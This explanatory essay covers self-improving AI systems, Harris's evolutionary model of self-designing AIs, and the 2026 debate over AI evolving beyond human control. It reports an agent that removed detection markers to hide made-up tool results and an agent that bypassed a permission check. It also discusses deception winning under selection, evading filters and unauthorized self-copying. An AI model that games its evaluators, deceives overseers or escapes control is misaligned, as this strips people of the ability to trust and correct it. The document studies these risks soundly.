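AlphaEvolve applies the same principle to algorithms instead of agents. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system for problems whose solutions a computer can score. The user supplies a scoring program and a first solution, which can be very crude, and marks the parts of the code that may change. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following cycle:

1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with several other programs that serve as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
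2. A language model proposes specific replacements for pieces of the parent's code. Most proposals come from a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and occasional better ones from Gemini 2.0 Pro.
3. The scoring program runs the result, starting with easy tests so that bad programs drop out early. Testing a single candidate can take around 100 hours of computing.
4. The new program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a range of good but different programs.

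The system also evolves some of the instructions in its own prompts, which is a modest way of improving the improver.

Novikov and colleagues measured what each part of the system contributed by removing parts and having it search for faster ways to multiply matrices. The system did worse when every prompt contained the original program instead of evolved ones, when prompts lacked background on the problem, and when only a small language model wrote the edits. Selection and the quality of the proposed edits therefore both matter, and a developer who starts with a weaker model gets less from the same evolutionary method.

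AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this kind, from 1969, needed 49. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on the systems that train and run its own models. The system improved code that multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini, the family of models that powers AlphaEvolve. The new code ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days, while engineers had previously spent several months on such tuning, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement of *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Another evolved program assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers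 and recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity that would otherwise go unused. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, though other design tools caught the same inefficiency on their own.

Together these make a self-improvement loop, because Gemini helped reduce Gemini's training time. So far the loop is weak and slow. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and estimate that each cycle takes months. If every cycle cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 cycles. Google DeepMind's later update on *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google regularly uses the system to design its next AI chips, and that the system found better rules for managing fast-access memory in two days, a job that had previously taken people months.

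Other developers don't have to build such a tool. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to the product manager Anant Nawalgaria, and the payments company Klarna has used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. There are also open-source versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which can use models whose weights anyone can download, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. That suggests a system that starts with a weaker model needn't end up behind, but some of these problems may leave little room for improvement. Novikov and colleagues think that many of the mathematical records AlphaEvolve matched were already the best possible, and on such a problem every sufficiently good system gets the same score.

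### Improving the improver

The two main successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2026 change how the system finds improvements. The original uses an agent's own score to pick promising parents, but an agent that programs well may not produce good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang et al., 2026) instead estimates each agent's promise from its descendants' test scores. The paper reports better results than earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot, using fewer processor hours. An agent evolved with the small model GPT-5 mini also worked with the larger GPT-5, matching the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite. Because the two SWE-bench tests come from the same larger collection, this is better evidence of transfer to a new model than to new kinds of work.

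It is still unclear whether a system can get better at improving things in general. Editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that gets better at programming also gets better at editing agents. An agent that evolved to write better poetry would not gain that skill. In the original system, the step that decides what to change next is also fixed and written by people.

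Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does a task and another that edits programs and can rewrite itself. The underlying model still doesn't change. The researchers evolved hyperagents for 100 iterations on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot.

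The hyperagents' median score on new test cases over five runs rose from 0 to 0.710 for paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 for robotics. A version with a fixed editor scored 0 on paper review and 0.213 on robotics. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 on both tasks, but 0.590 and 0.348 after people adapted its instructions to each one. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted version was not statistically significant, so their main advantage was that they did not need this human work.

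The first of these gains looks larger than it is, because part of it came from learning to answer in the right format. The starting program scored 0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, while random guessing would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the editor had improved. They gave hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics a new task, grading solutions to very hard mathematics problems. For 50 iterations the editor stayed fixed and only the grading program could change. All the programs scored at or near zero at the start, the original because it again gave its answers in the wrong format, and the evolved ones because they had adapted to different tasks.

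| Carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain in grading score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the program that does the task | 0.100 |
| Only the editor | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that an improver got better, because nearly all of the benefit came from the editor. The evolved editors had acquired some general habits. They kept a record of scores across generations and stored notes for later versions to read, so those versions directly inherited what an ancestor had learned.

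The notes also include an example of mixing two versions. According to one note, version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, version 64 was more balanced, and a new version should combine the strengths of both. According to another, written twenty minutes later, the latest changes had overcorrected, so the program now accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The next edit was meant to correct this.

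The advantage of a better editor faded in a longer test. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations and let the editor change. Runs that began with an evolved hyperagent improved sooner, but they ended at 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the original one, a difference well within chance. Both groups may have been approaching a ceiling, since a grader designed by experts scored 0.670. When the system started from that expert grader, with an evolved editor, it reached 0.700. A good starting design may therefore still have helped, though the differences are small for tests this noisy.

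Other researchers are making the improvement procedure itself editable. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026) describes MetaSkill-Evolve, in which two sets of instructions evolve at different speeds. One is for doing tasks, and the other is for analyzing failures, dividing the system's budget and proposing revisions. Each lineage keeps its own version of both, so lineages can differ in how they improve as well as in what they can do.

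### What the loops leave fixed

The largest restriction is that agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagent experiments could not alter the weights of their underlying models, which companies had already trained. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions to rewrite the program that trains the model, but they left this out because training is expensive. AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of later Gemini models, which saves computing time but does not directly make the models more capable.

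The test also stays fixed, and the search can exploit its flaws. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that diagnosed failures could see the private tests used for scoring, so in principle it could have helped an agent hard-code the answers. The researchers inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this. In the hyperagent experiments, the final test questions were hidden from the agents, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still game the scores used during evolution.

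Selection can also inflate a score without any cheating. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided its evolution but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the wider test. When a system picks the highest of many noisy scores, that score partly reflects luck, and some edits may have suited only those particular tasks.

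People still have to design the test, and that can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve relies on automatic scoring, so it cannot easily handle problems that need physical experiments.

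*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, states that these machines improve more when they receive more computing. That holds over the 80 iterations tested, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether longer runs would keep improving, and say the hyperagent results do not show unlimited or accelerating progress. Agents can learn only so much from a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, as in Avida's simple environments. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating new tasks as the agents improve. This might prevent stalling, but it would make progress harder to measure, because scores on different tasks are not directly comparable.

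## A mathematical model of AIs that design their successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents ran for at most 200 iterations, and the model underneath them never changed. A long chain of AIs that each design the next one might behave differently. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026), of University College London's Institute of Neurology, adapted the standard equations of evolution to programs that propose their own successors and proved what happens to them in the long run.

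### A tree with no way back

Standard models of biological evolution use a fixed list of genetic types, and mutation can lead from any type to any other. A population in these models eventually settles into a stable mix of types. Its starting make-up affects its total size but not that mix.

Harris expects self-designing AIs to evolve differently from DNA-based life. DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an advanced AI could design a successor that has little in common with itself. The number of programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage would essentially never return to an earlier design.

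The model therefore replaces the list of types with an infinite tree. Each program is a point on the tree, its branches lead to the successors it might propose, and no branch leads back. The programs determine the proposals, and *Q<sub>nm</sub>* is the probability that program *m* proposes program *n*. Harris treats this as a mechanical consequence of the program's code and the computer it runs on, which people cannot control. People do control fitness, *f<sub>m</sub>*, because they decide how much compute each program's descendants receive. They might decide by measuring how well the program does some other job, or by talking to it and forming a judgment. If the population contains an amount *y<sub>m</sub>* of program *m*, the next generation contains

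$$y_n = Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m$$

of its successor *n*. So one unit of a program that has fitness 1.5 and proposes two successors equally often leaves 0.75 units of each.

### Why fitness can fall

Fisher's theorem covers only programs that copy themselves exactly. When programs design new successors, average fitness can fall. Harris shows this with the simplest possible tree, a single line in which every program proposes exactly one successor. All the programs in a generation are then identical, so selection has no effect and average fitness is the fitness of the latest design. That fitness could halve at every step (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) towards zero.

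Harris points out that a capable AI might keep designing worse successors because a temporary drop could be a necessary step towards something better. Scores also dipped on the way to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

### What decides survival

A program with many immediate offspring can still lose out if those offspring design poor successors. Harris therefore measures long-run success by the growth of all of a program's descendants together. If one unit of program *n* has *Z<sub>n</sub>*(*s*) units of descendants after *s* generations, its lineage exponent is

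$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}.$$

This is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. It equals the *s*-th root of the product of the descendants' average fitness in each generation.

Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. If each starts with one unit, A has three units of descendants after one generation and B has one. A's lineage then stops growing, and B's overtakes it in the fourth generation. After 20 generations, A's descendants make up about 0.1% of the population. The exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

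A program's exponent can never be higher than its parent's, because the parent's descendants include all of the child's. Harris proves that a lineage's share of the population shrinks to zero if its exponent is lower than the first program's, a process he calls "winnowing". But lineages with equal exponents can still fare differently, because the exponent doesn't reflect slow losses. Some lineages also have no single exponent, for example when their fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in ever longer stretches. Two such lineages could take turns dominating the population indefinitely.

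*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) had already made a similar point about judging an AI by its successors, using an economic model. In the model, machines divide their output between consumption goods and new hardware, and each new machine needs an AI to run it. An AI is optimally aligned only if the AI it promotes is too.

Because growth multiplies across generations, one disastrous generation can also end a lineage. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give an example using the same model of selection as Lo and Zhao's comparison of Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution. The environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. If all copies always complete the task, they die out in the first generation that rewards conduct, so the lineage has only an 11% chance of surviving ten generations.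 In the fastest-growing lineage, copies again match the odds, completing the task 80% of the time and following the rule 20% of the time, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time instead of 80%. This result depends on all copies facing the same conditions and on copies that fail leaving no successors.

### The binary tree, worked through

Harris also works through a tree in which every exponent can be calculated. The first program has fitness 1 and proposes two successors with equal probability, one fitter by 0.5 and one less fit by 0.5. Each of those also proposes two successors, which differ from it by 0.25, and the difference keeps halving with each generation, so future changes can never add up to more than the latest one. A program's lineage exponent is the highest fitness its descendants can approach.

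| Program | Fitness | Share of its generation | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| Its better child | 1.5 | 50% | 2 |
| Its worse child | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| Better child of the better child | 1.75 | 37.5% | 2 |
| Worse child of the better child | 1.25 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| Better child of the worse child | 0.75 | 12.5% | 1 |
| Worse child of the worse child | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.5 |

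The lineage of the first program's worse child shrinks from 50% of the population to 25%, then 10%, then 4%. The lineage of the program with fitness 1.25 also dies out, even though that program is fitter than the first and starts with as large a share as its better sibling. Because it is the worse of the two siblings, its descendants' fitness is capped at 1.5. Only programs descended through an unbroken run of better children keep a lasting share. Average fitness rises from 1 to 1.25 in the second generation, 1.45 in the third and 1.55 in the fourth, and approaches 2, although no program reaches 2.

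### The locking condition

Fitness rises in the binary tree because of how that tree is built. Harris looked for a condition that would guarantee a good result on any tree, and found one he calls "*η*-locking" (*η* is the Greek letter eta). Every program must have at least some fixed probability *η* of leaving a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any reachable program has or approaches, and nearly all programs end up close to it.

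Locking stops the long-run decline of the single line whose fitness halves at every step. Suppose 10% of each program's offspring are locked copies. Locked copies of the first program make up 10% of the next generation, then 18%, 45%, 80% and 93% of the following ones, because their fitness stays at 1 while later designs get worse. A population with locking therefore never ends up less fit than it started.

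The general proof compares the growth rates of two groups of programs. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and *η* is 10%. The first group contains all the locked copies with fitness above 1.9, and the second contains everything else. In the second group, programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9 per generation. Fitter programs multiply by up to 2, but at least 10% of their offspring are locked copies that belong to the first group, so each adds at most 1.8 programs to the second. The second group therefore grows by at most a factor of 1.9 per generation. Some reachable program has a fitness above 1.9, say 1.95, and its locked copies multiply by 1.95 in every generation, so the first group takes over. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2.

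This can be slow. In the example, the odds shift in favor of the better group by less than 3% per generation, and the theorem puts no limit on how long the process takes. Almost the whole population also ends up as locked copies, which design nothing new. Progress can continue as long as a few unlocked programs keep finding better designs, whose locked copies then displace the older ones.

Weaker assumptions give much weaker results. If each program only has a probability *η* of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself, the long-run average growth factor is at least *η* times the highest reachable fitness. With the numbers above, that minimum is 0.2 when the highest reachable fitness is 2, and average fitness may rise and fall forever. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking doesn't ensure that most programs become fitter. Harris constructs a case, with *η* at 10% and another 10%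 of offspring going to the next improved design, in which a few programs become ever fitter while programs with fitness zero can repeatedly make up nearly 80% of the population.

An operator could come close to locking by reserving a tenth of each program's compute for exact copies of that program. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar by keeping old agents available. But a locked copy must also keep the same fitness forever, so people must never change how they judge it.

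### What the first program limits

The maximum in the theorem is the highest fitness reachable from the first program, so a different first program may have a different maximum. Suppose one developer starts with the program of fitness 1.25 from the table, another starts with the first program, whose fitness is 1, and their populations never compete. The developer who starts at 1.25 is ahead for two generations and behind from the third onwards. That developer's population approaches a fitness of 1.5 while the other approaches 2, so self-improvement does not erase the difference in starting design here.

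If the two populations compete for the same compute, the one with the lower exponent disappears, even if it starts out larger. A locked line with fitness 2 that starts a thousand times smaller than one with fitness 1.5 catches up in about 24 generations. If two locked lines have equal fitness, their ratio stays constant in this model, so a nine-to-one head start lasts.

Two populations could reach the same fitness with different programs, because the theorem doesn't determine which programs have that fitness. The model can't test Yampolskiy's idea that all self-improving systems converge on one architecture, because it rules out convergence by assumption. Harris arranges the possible programs in a tree, with only one path to each, so two lineages that have split can never arrive at the same program.

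Some designs that are reachable in the model would probably never appear in a real population of a few thousand programs. The model tracks proportions, so a successor that a program proposes once in a trillion trials makes up a trillionth of the population from the start. Funding also affects which designs are reachable, because a program that receives no compute has no descendants. An operator who cuts off every design that scores worse than its parent may block the only path to the best design.

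### Capability and deception

In the model, a program's fitness is whatever leads people to allocate compute to it, which may differ from its utility, or how good it is for people. Harris proves that if the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, a population that converges on maximum fitness also converges on the average utility at that level. Without the bound, a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, so the expected outcome could be terrible even if nearly every program were excellent.

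The result on deception treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from fooling the people who evaluate the program. Harris assumes that the two evolve independently, so that a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. Under locking and bounded fitness, both parts then converge to their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.5, a program needs the most of both to reach the maximum fitness of 2. An honest program with full capability has fitness 1.5, so the number of its locked copies falls by a quarter in each generation relative to the number of locked copies of a program with fitness 2. After 16 generations, this ratio has fallen to 1% of its initial value.

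This conclusion follows largely from the assumptions. Any trait that adds to fitness without a tradeoff will spread, and the same proof would apply to politeness if it met that condition. Whether deception spreads therefore depends on whether it adds to fitness and whether it involves a tradeoff. If every gain in deception required an equal loss of capability, all mixtures would be equally fit and selection would favor neither trait. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough, deception would lower fitness and selection would act against it.

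As a remedy, Harris proposes allocating compute by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, without human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the task, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people.

But the proof doesn't depend on what the second trait is, so if cheating on an automated test adds to fitness, the same theorem predicts maximum cheating. According to *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, current AIs routinely hard-code the answers to test cases and train on test data to score well. Objective criteria would therefore replace one kind of gaming with another. That may still be an improvement, since a program good at cheating on benchmarks may be less dangerous than one good at manipulating its overseers.

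A fixed test can also miss harm that involves no deception. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent that gets a high score by bypassing a permission check and stores the trick as a reusable skill. If the test rewards finished tasks and ignores permissions, selection keeps the trick, and models trained on the agent's work may inherit it. The paper also warns that if developers revise the evaluator using outputs it has already selected, each round can reinforce its tendency to miss the same failures.

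*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates models whose "beliefs" each have a test score and a separate true value. Beliefs that score well but do harm count as deceptive. Selection raised the deceptive share from an expected 25% to about 35% when scores had no correlation with value, and there were no deceptive beliefs when the correlation was perfect. Better evaluators alone cut the deceptive share by 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores, and updating the test alone reduced the models' true value. Combining better evaluators, test updates and random mutation cut the deceptive share by 9 points compared with the baseline, without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it's unclear which of them are necessary for this result.

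Tests that keep changing do better in these simulations, but Harris's convergence theorem requires locked copies to keep the same fitness forever. A developer who updates the test to catch new tricks therefore loses the theorem's guarantee, while keeping the test fixed gives programs unlimited time to exploit it.

### What the model leaves out

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or compete strategically. They can't adjust their designs in response to the rest of the population or to how people behave, and people don't respond to them either. The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing part of an old one, though the language models in systems such as AlphaEvolve can already combine parts of several earlier programs. Mixing could let a lineage reach designs that neither parent could reach alone, which would make the outcome depend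 less on the first program.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the model and adds the human response it leaves out. In this version, the copies in an AI lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. People help restore copies after a failure, and they favor those that have been useful to them. A copy reproduces less when it helps people, but its lineage is more likely to survive a failure. Suppose a failure occurs in 2% of generations, helping people uses 10% of a copy's resources, people can perfectly identify the helpful copies, and the AIs can't restore themselves. Selection then favors lineages that help 20% of the time.

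That share falls as the AIs get better at restoring themselves. With the same numbers, the share reaches zero once their capacity to do so exceeds about a fifth of what people can provide. Lo and Zhao also find that when evaluation is imperfect, moderate penalties favor genuine compliance, but very strong ones can make it more advantageous for a lineage to fake compliance or evade control.

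## Whether AI systems could evolve outside human control

Harris's model assumes that people decide how much compute each program's descendants receive. A population that could get its own compute, or copy itself without permission, would break that assumption. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI may be heading that way. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

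The three distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises by itself in an open environment and human control erodes. The scenarios differ in who or what decides which programs get copied. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine belong to the breeder scenario because people chose their tests, even though a computer runs them. Tierra was a small ecosystem, since Ray set no goal and the programs that copied themselves best became more common.

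### Hendrycks and the domestication objection

The warning builds on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. In lecture slides from 2024, Hendrycks argues that evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behavior, and that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

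The second step relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of the conditions for evolution: variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection can favor altruism, for example between relatives or partners who return favors, but Hendrycks thinks those circumstances are unlikely to hold for AIs that surpass people.

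The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich published the main objection in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has often produced the opposite of selfishness. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so meekness spreads. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve, and that Hendrycks's conclusion needs blind selection, which Lewontin's conditions don't require.

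Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. An animal that regains control of its own reproduction has gone feral. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild with variants of itself. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

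Commercial competition is a harder case, because a market can produce results that no single company wanted. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this but argue that even ruthless competition is not blind selection, since consumers and developers still choose. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could pose a grave danger.

They also describe a possibility that fits neither scenario well. AIs that had escaped human control might plan their own evolution and choose which changes to keep. The result would then depend on what those AIs wanted and on whether their goals survived the changes.

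### Why breeding for ability might weaken control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. People bred cattle for milk and corn for larger stalks, traits that don't help a cow or a plant escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets people control other species. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

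The "more able" part is hard to dispute, but "more likely" needs further argument. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and that these computers now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example is limited because, as Boudry and Friederich observe in a joint paper, a chess program has no conception of itself or its situation. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that have one.

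Müller and his co-authors also argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that one copy in a million can evade a filter that deletes 99% of the others in each round. By the formula for the spread of a variant, evaders would make up half the population after three rounds, or after 20 rounds if the filter deleted only 50%. But the stricter filter can be the better choice when the population is small. A population of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing even one evader, and three rounds at 99% would almost certainly delete every copy.

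A program does not have to be clever to cause trouble in this way. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behavior of mammals, which are far more complex. This is why the PNAS paper treats AI's ability to evolve towards greater complexity as a more important milestone than human-level intelligence.

### Plug-and-play evolution

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* bases its argument about speed mostly on variation, describing several ways AI could acquire useful changes without waiting for lucky mutations. Developers can attach an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behavior, or merge the parameters of several models. Language models can also draw on large libraries of public code and work out which functions would help a system survive or replicate. The paper compares this plug-and-play evolution to bacteria that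 pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, and to cancers that take over developmental programs the body already has.

Boudry and Friederich draw a different conclusion from the same kind of sharing. They argue that when innovations pass freely between lineages, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection weakens. Both sides can be right. If a useful module reaches every lineage within a week, the whole population improves quickly, but no lineage keeps an advantage, much as learning removed the differences between lineages in Lo and Zhao's model. Selection can also act on the module itself, because a module that is easily copied will spread no matter which system carries it.

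According to the PNAS paper, AI has not yet begun to evolve outside human control, because people still maintain the systems and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution. The paper also rates the breeder scenario as less likely to end in catastrophe than the ecosystem scenario.

Their largest claim is that evolvable AI could be a "major transition", one of the rare reorganizations of life, such as the step from single cells to multicellular bodies. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the trends they cite, such as growing complexity and teams of agents that work as one, also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so these trends don't yet show that a transition is under way.

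### The 2026 exchange

Boudry answered the PNAS paper on May 19 in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and later condensed the argument into a letter to PNAS. The essay disputes the paper's examples one by one. For example, the paper presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that the machine's selective pressure comes from coding benchmarks that people designed, and that none of its agents reproduces in the wild.

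Boudry also responds to the paper's objection that nobody controls replication centrally once a model's weights are public, because users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify it. He compares this to the history of crops and dogs, which countless people bred without any central plan. He adds that having many breeders with different aims makes it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type. If someone selects a model for addictiveness or for evading filters, Boudry blames that person's intentions, as one would blame a tobacco company for its cigarettes.

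This classification seems right, but it gives limited comfort. AI systems that people select for evading filters become good at it, and they would have a better start if they ever went feral. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AIs eventually will go feral, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without truly catastrophic results, and he expects well-aligned AIs to help the defenders.

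In *Reply to Boudry*, published in PNAS on July 2, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stand by the claim that breeding can go wrong even while people control it, because testing of complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, and testers likewise see what a system does without understanding why. Such tests miss rare failures. A system that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing a 1,000-use test without a failure, but would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

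Müller and colleagues write that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. They cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and, in some cases, without authorization. They think this copying makes the move to the ecosystem scenario possible, though they do not regard it as a product of evolution.

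In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that people increasingly select AI systems without understanding their inner workings, and that this carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders knew nothing about genetics either. He mainly disputes the claim that AI systems deceive. Successful deception helps an animal spread its genes, but he argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future propagation does not depend on fooling anyone. He attributes its apparent deception to imitation of deceptive people in the training text.

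That may describe a chatbot whose developers ignore the conversation, but not a system in which test scores determine which agents get copied. Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments in which an agent had to stop making up results from tools it had not used. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the made-up results. This matters even if the agent wanted nothing, because when higher scores usually bring more descendants, fooling the evaluator helps an agent leave more of them. Harris's result on deception covers this case, in which people still allocate the compute.

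Boudry's stronger reply is that developers notice such behavior and select against it. The PNAS authors doubt that developers will notice all of it.

On July 10, PNAS published a letter that tries to make the dispute measurable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an AI system, together with the software around it, contains a working evolutionary loop. They list five properties to assess:

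- whether it can create new instances of itself without human involvement
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist and pass to later versions
- whether it has ways of varying, such as rewriting its code or merging models
- whether anything selects among the variants, from benchmarks and market success to evading shutdown
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through browsers, cloud services or robots

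The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has heredity, variation and selection, but it scores low on the other two properties because people start its runs and confine its agents. This fits Boudry's reading of its present state, though a change in permissions could raise those two scores without any advance in the underlying model. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records and meet fixed conditions for release, such as a ban on unsupervised self-deployment and a requirement that variants be signed and revocable by developers. They don't give numerical thresholds, so regulators would still have to decide how much of each property is too much.

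### Disagreements about facts and about precaution

Research could settle some of the factual questions in this dispute. One is whether deceptive behavior passes from one generation of models to the next and makes them more likely to be copied. Another is whether general ability brings self-preservation with it or whether, as Boudry thinks, self-preservation takes a very long period of blind selection. A third is how close current systems are to maintaining and copying themselves without help, and the evidence on this question is changing fastest.

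Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that the principle counts the risks of a new technology but neglects the harm of going without it. His examples include opposition to nuclear power, which led to deaths from fossil fuel air pollution, and the suspension of a COVID vaccine over blood clots that the disease itself caused far more often. He concedes that a narrower rule against catastrophes might be reasonable.

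Boudry and the authors disagree less in practice than their argument suggests, because Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They still disagree about how far to go beyond that. The authors want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be absolute and complete, with human approval for deployment and reviews of adapters and merges. Applied strictly, that would be hard to reconcile with publishing model weights for anyone to copy and alter. Such a rule has real drawbacks even if the feral scenario never happens, so Boudry's objection is stronger against it than against the narrow ban.

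### How much of the speed claim needs an ecosystem

Steels calls how fast AI could evolve "deeply alarming", but most of the reasons for expecting speed, such as quick copying and edits proposed by models, apply just as well to breeding. In Lo and Zhao's model, too, the fast mechanisms get their long-run speed from learning and search. In their numerical example, where each variant can close at most half of the remaining gap, an unlimited number of variants per generation gives a long-run rate only about 1.9 times that of a single variant.

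An ecosystem would remove one important delay, the time people spend designing and running tests. The environment would test the programs, which could spread without anyone's approval. But the copies would have to find hardware, and blind selection needs many generations to establish small advantages. Boudry speaks of selfish drives emerging after thousands of generations in one essay and after millions in another. At one generation per day, 3,000 generations would take about eight years and a million about 2,700 years. At one per minute, a million would take less than two years.

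Simple forms of exploitation can evolve much sooner than complex traits. A single flipped bit was enough to turn a Tierra program into a parasite. A coherent drive for self-preservation in a large AI system is much more complicated, and neither side of the debate has evidence on how many generations it would take to evolve.

Fast evolution would also have different results in an ecosystem. Breeders can direct rapid improvement toward software engineering or mathematics, though their tests may be flawed. Without breeders, selection favors whatever increases the number of copies, which in Tierra made programs shorter. A feral population could therefore quickly become harder to remove without getting any better at designing AI.

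## How fast a self-improvement loop can run

A population of programs gets better at designing AI only if something selects for that ability. AI developers do select for it, because a system that does good research helps them build the next one. The gains from this loop can shrink from round to round, as they do in Yampolskiy's program that optimizes its own code, so an intelligence explosion might not follow, although I. J. Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* centers on how large the returns are when a mind reinvests its gains in improving itself. Economists have since tried to measure those returns.

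### Kinds of loop

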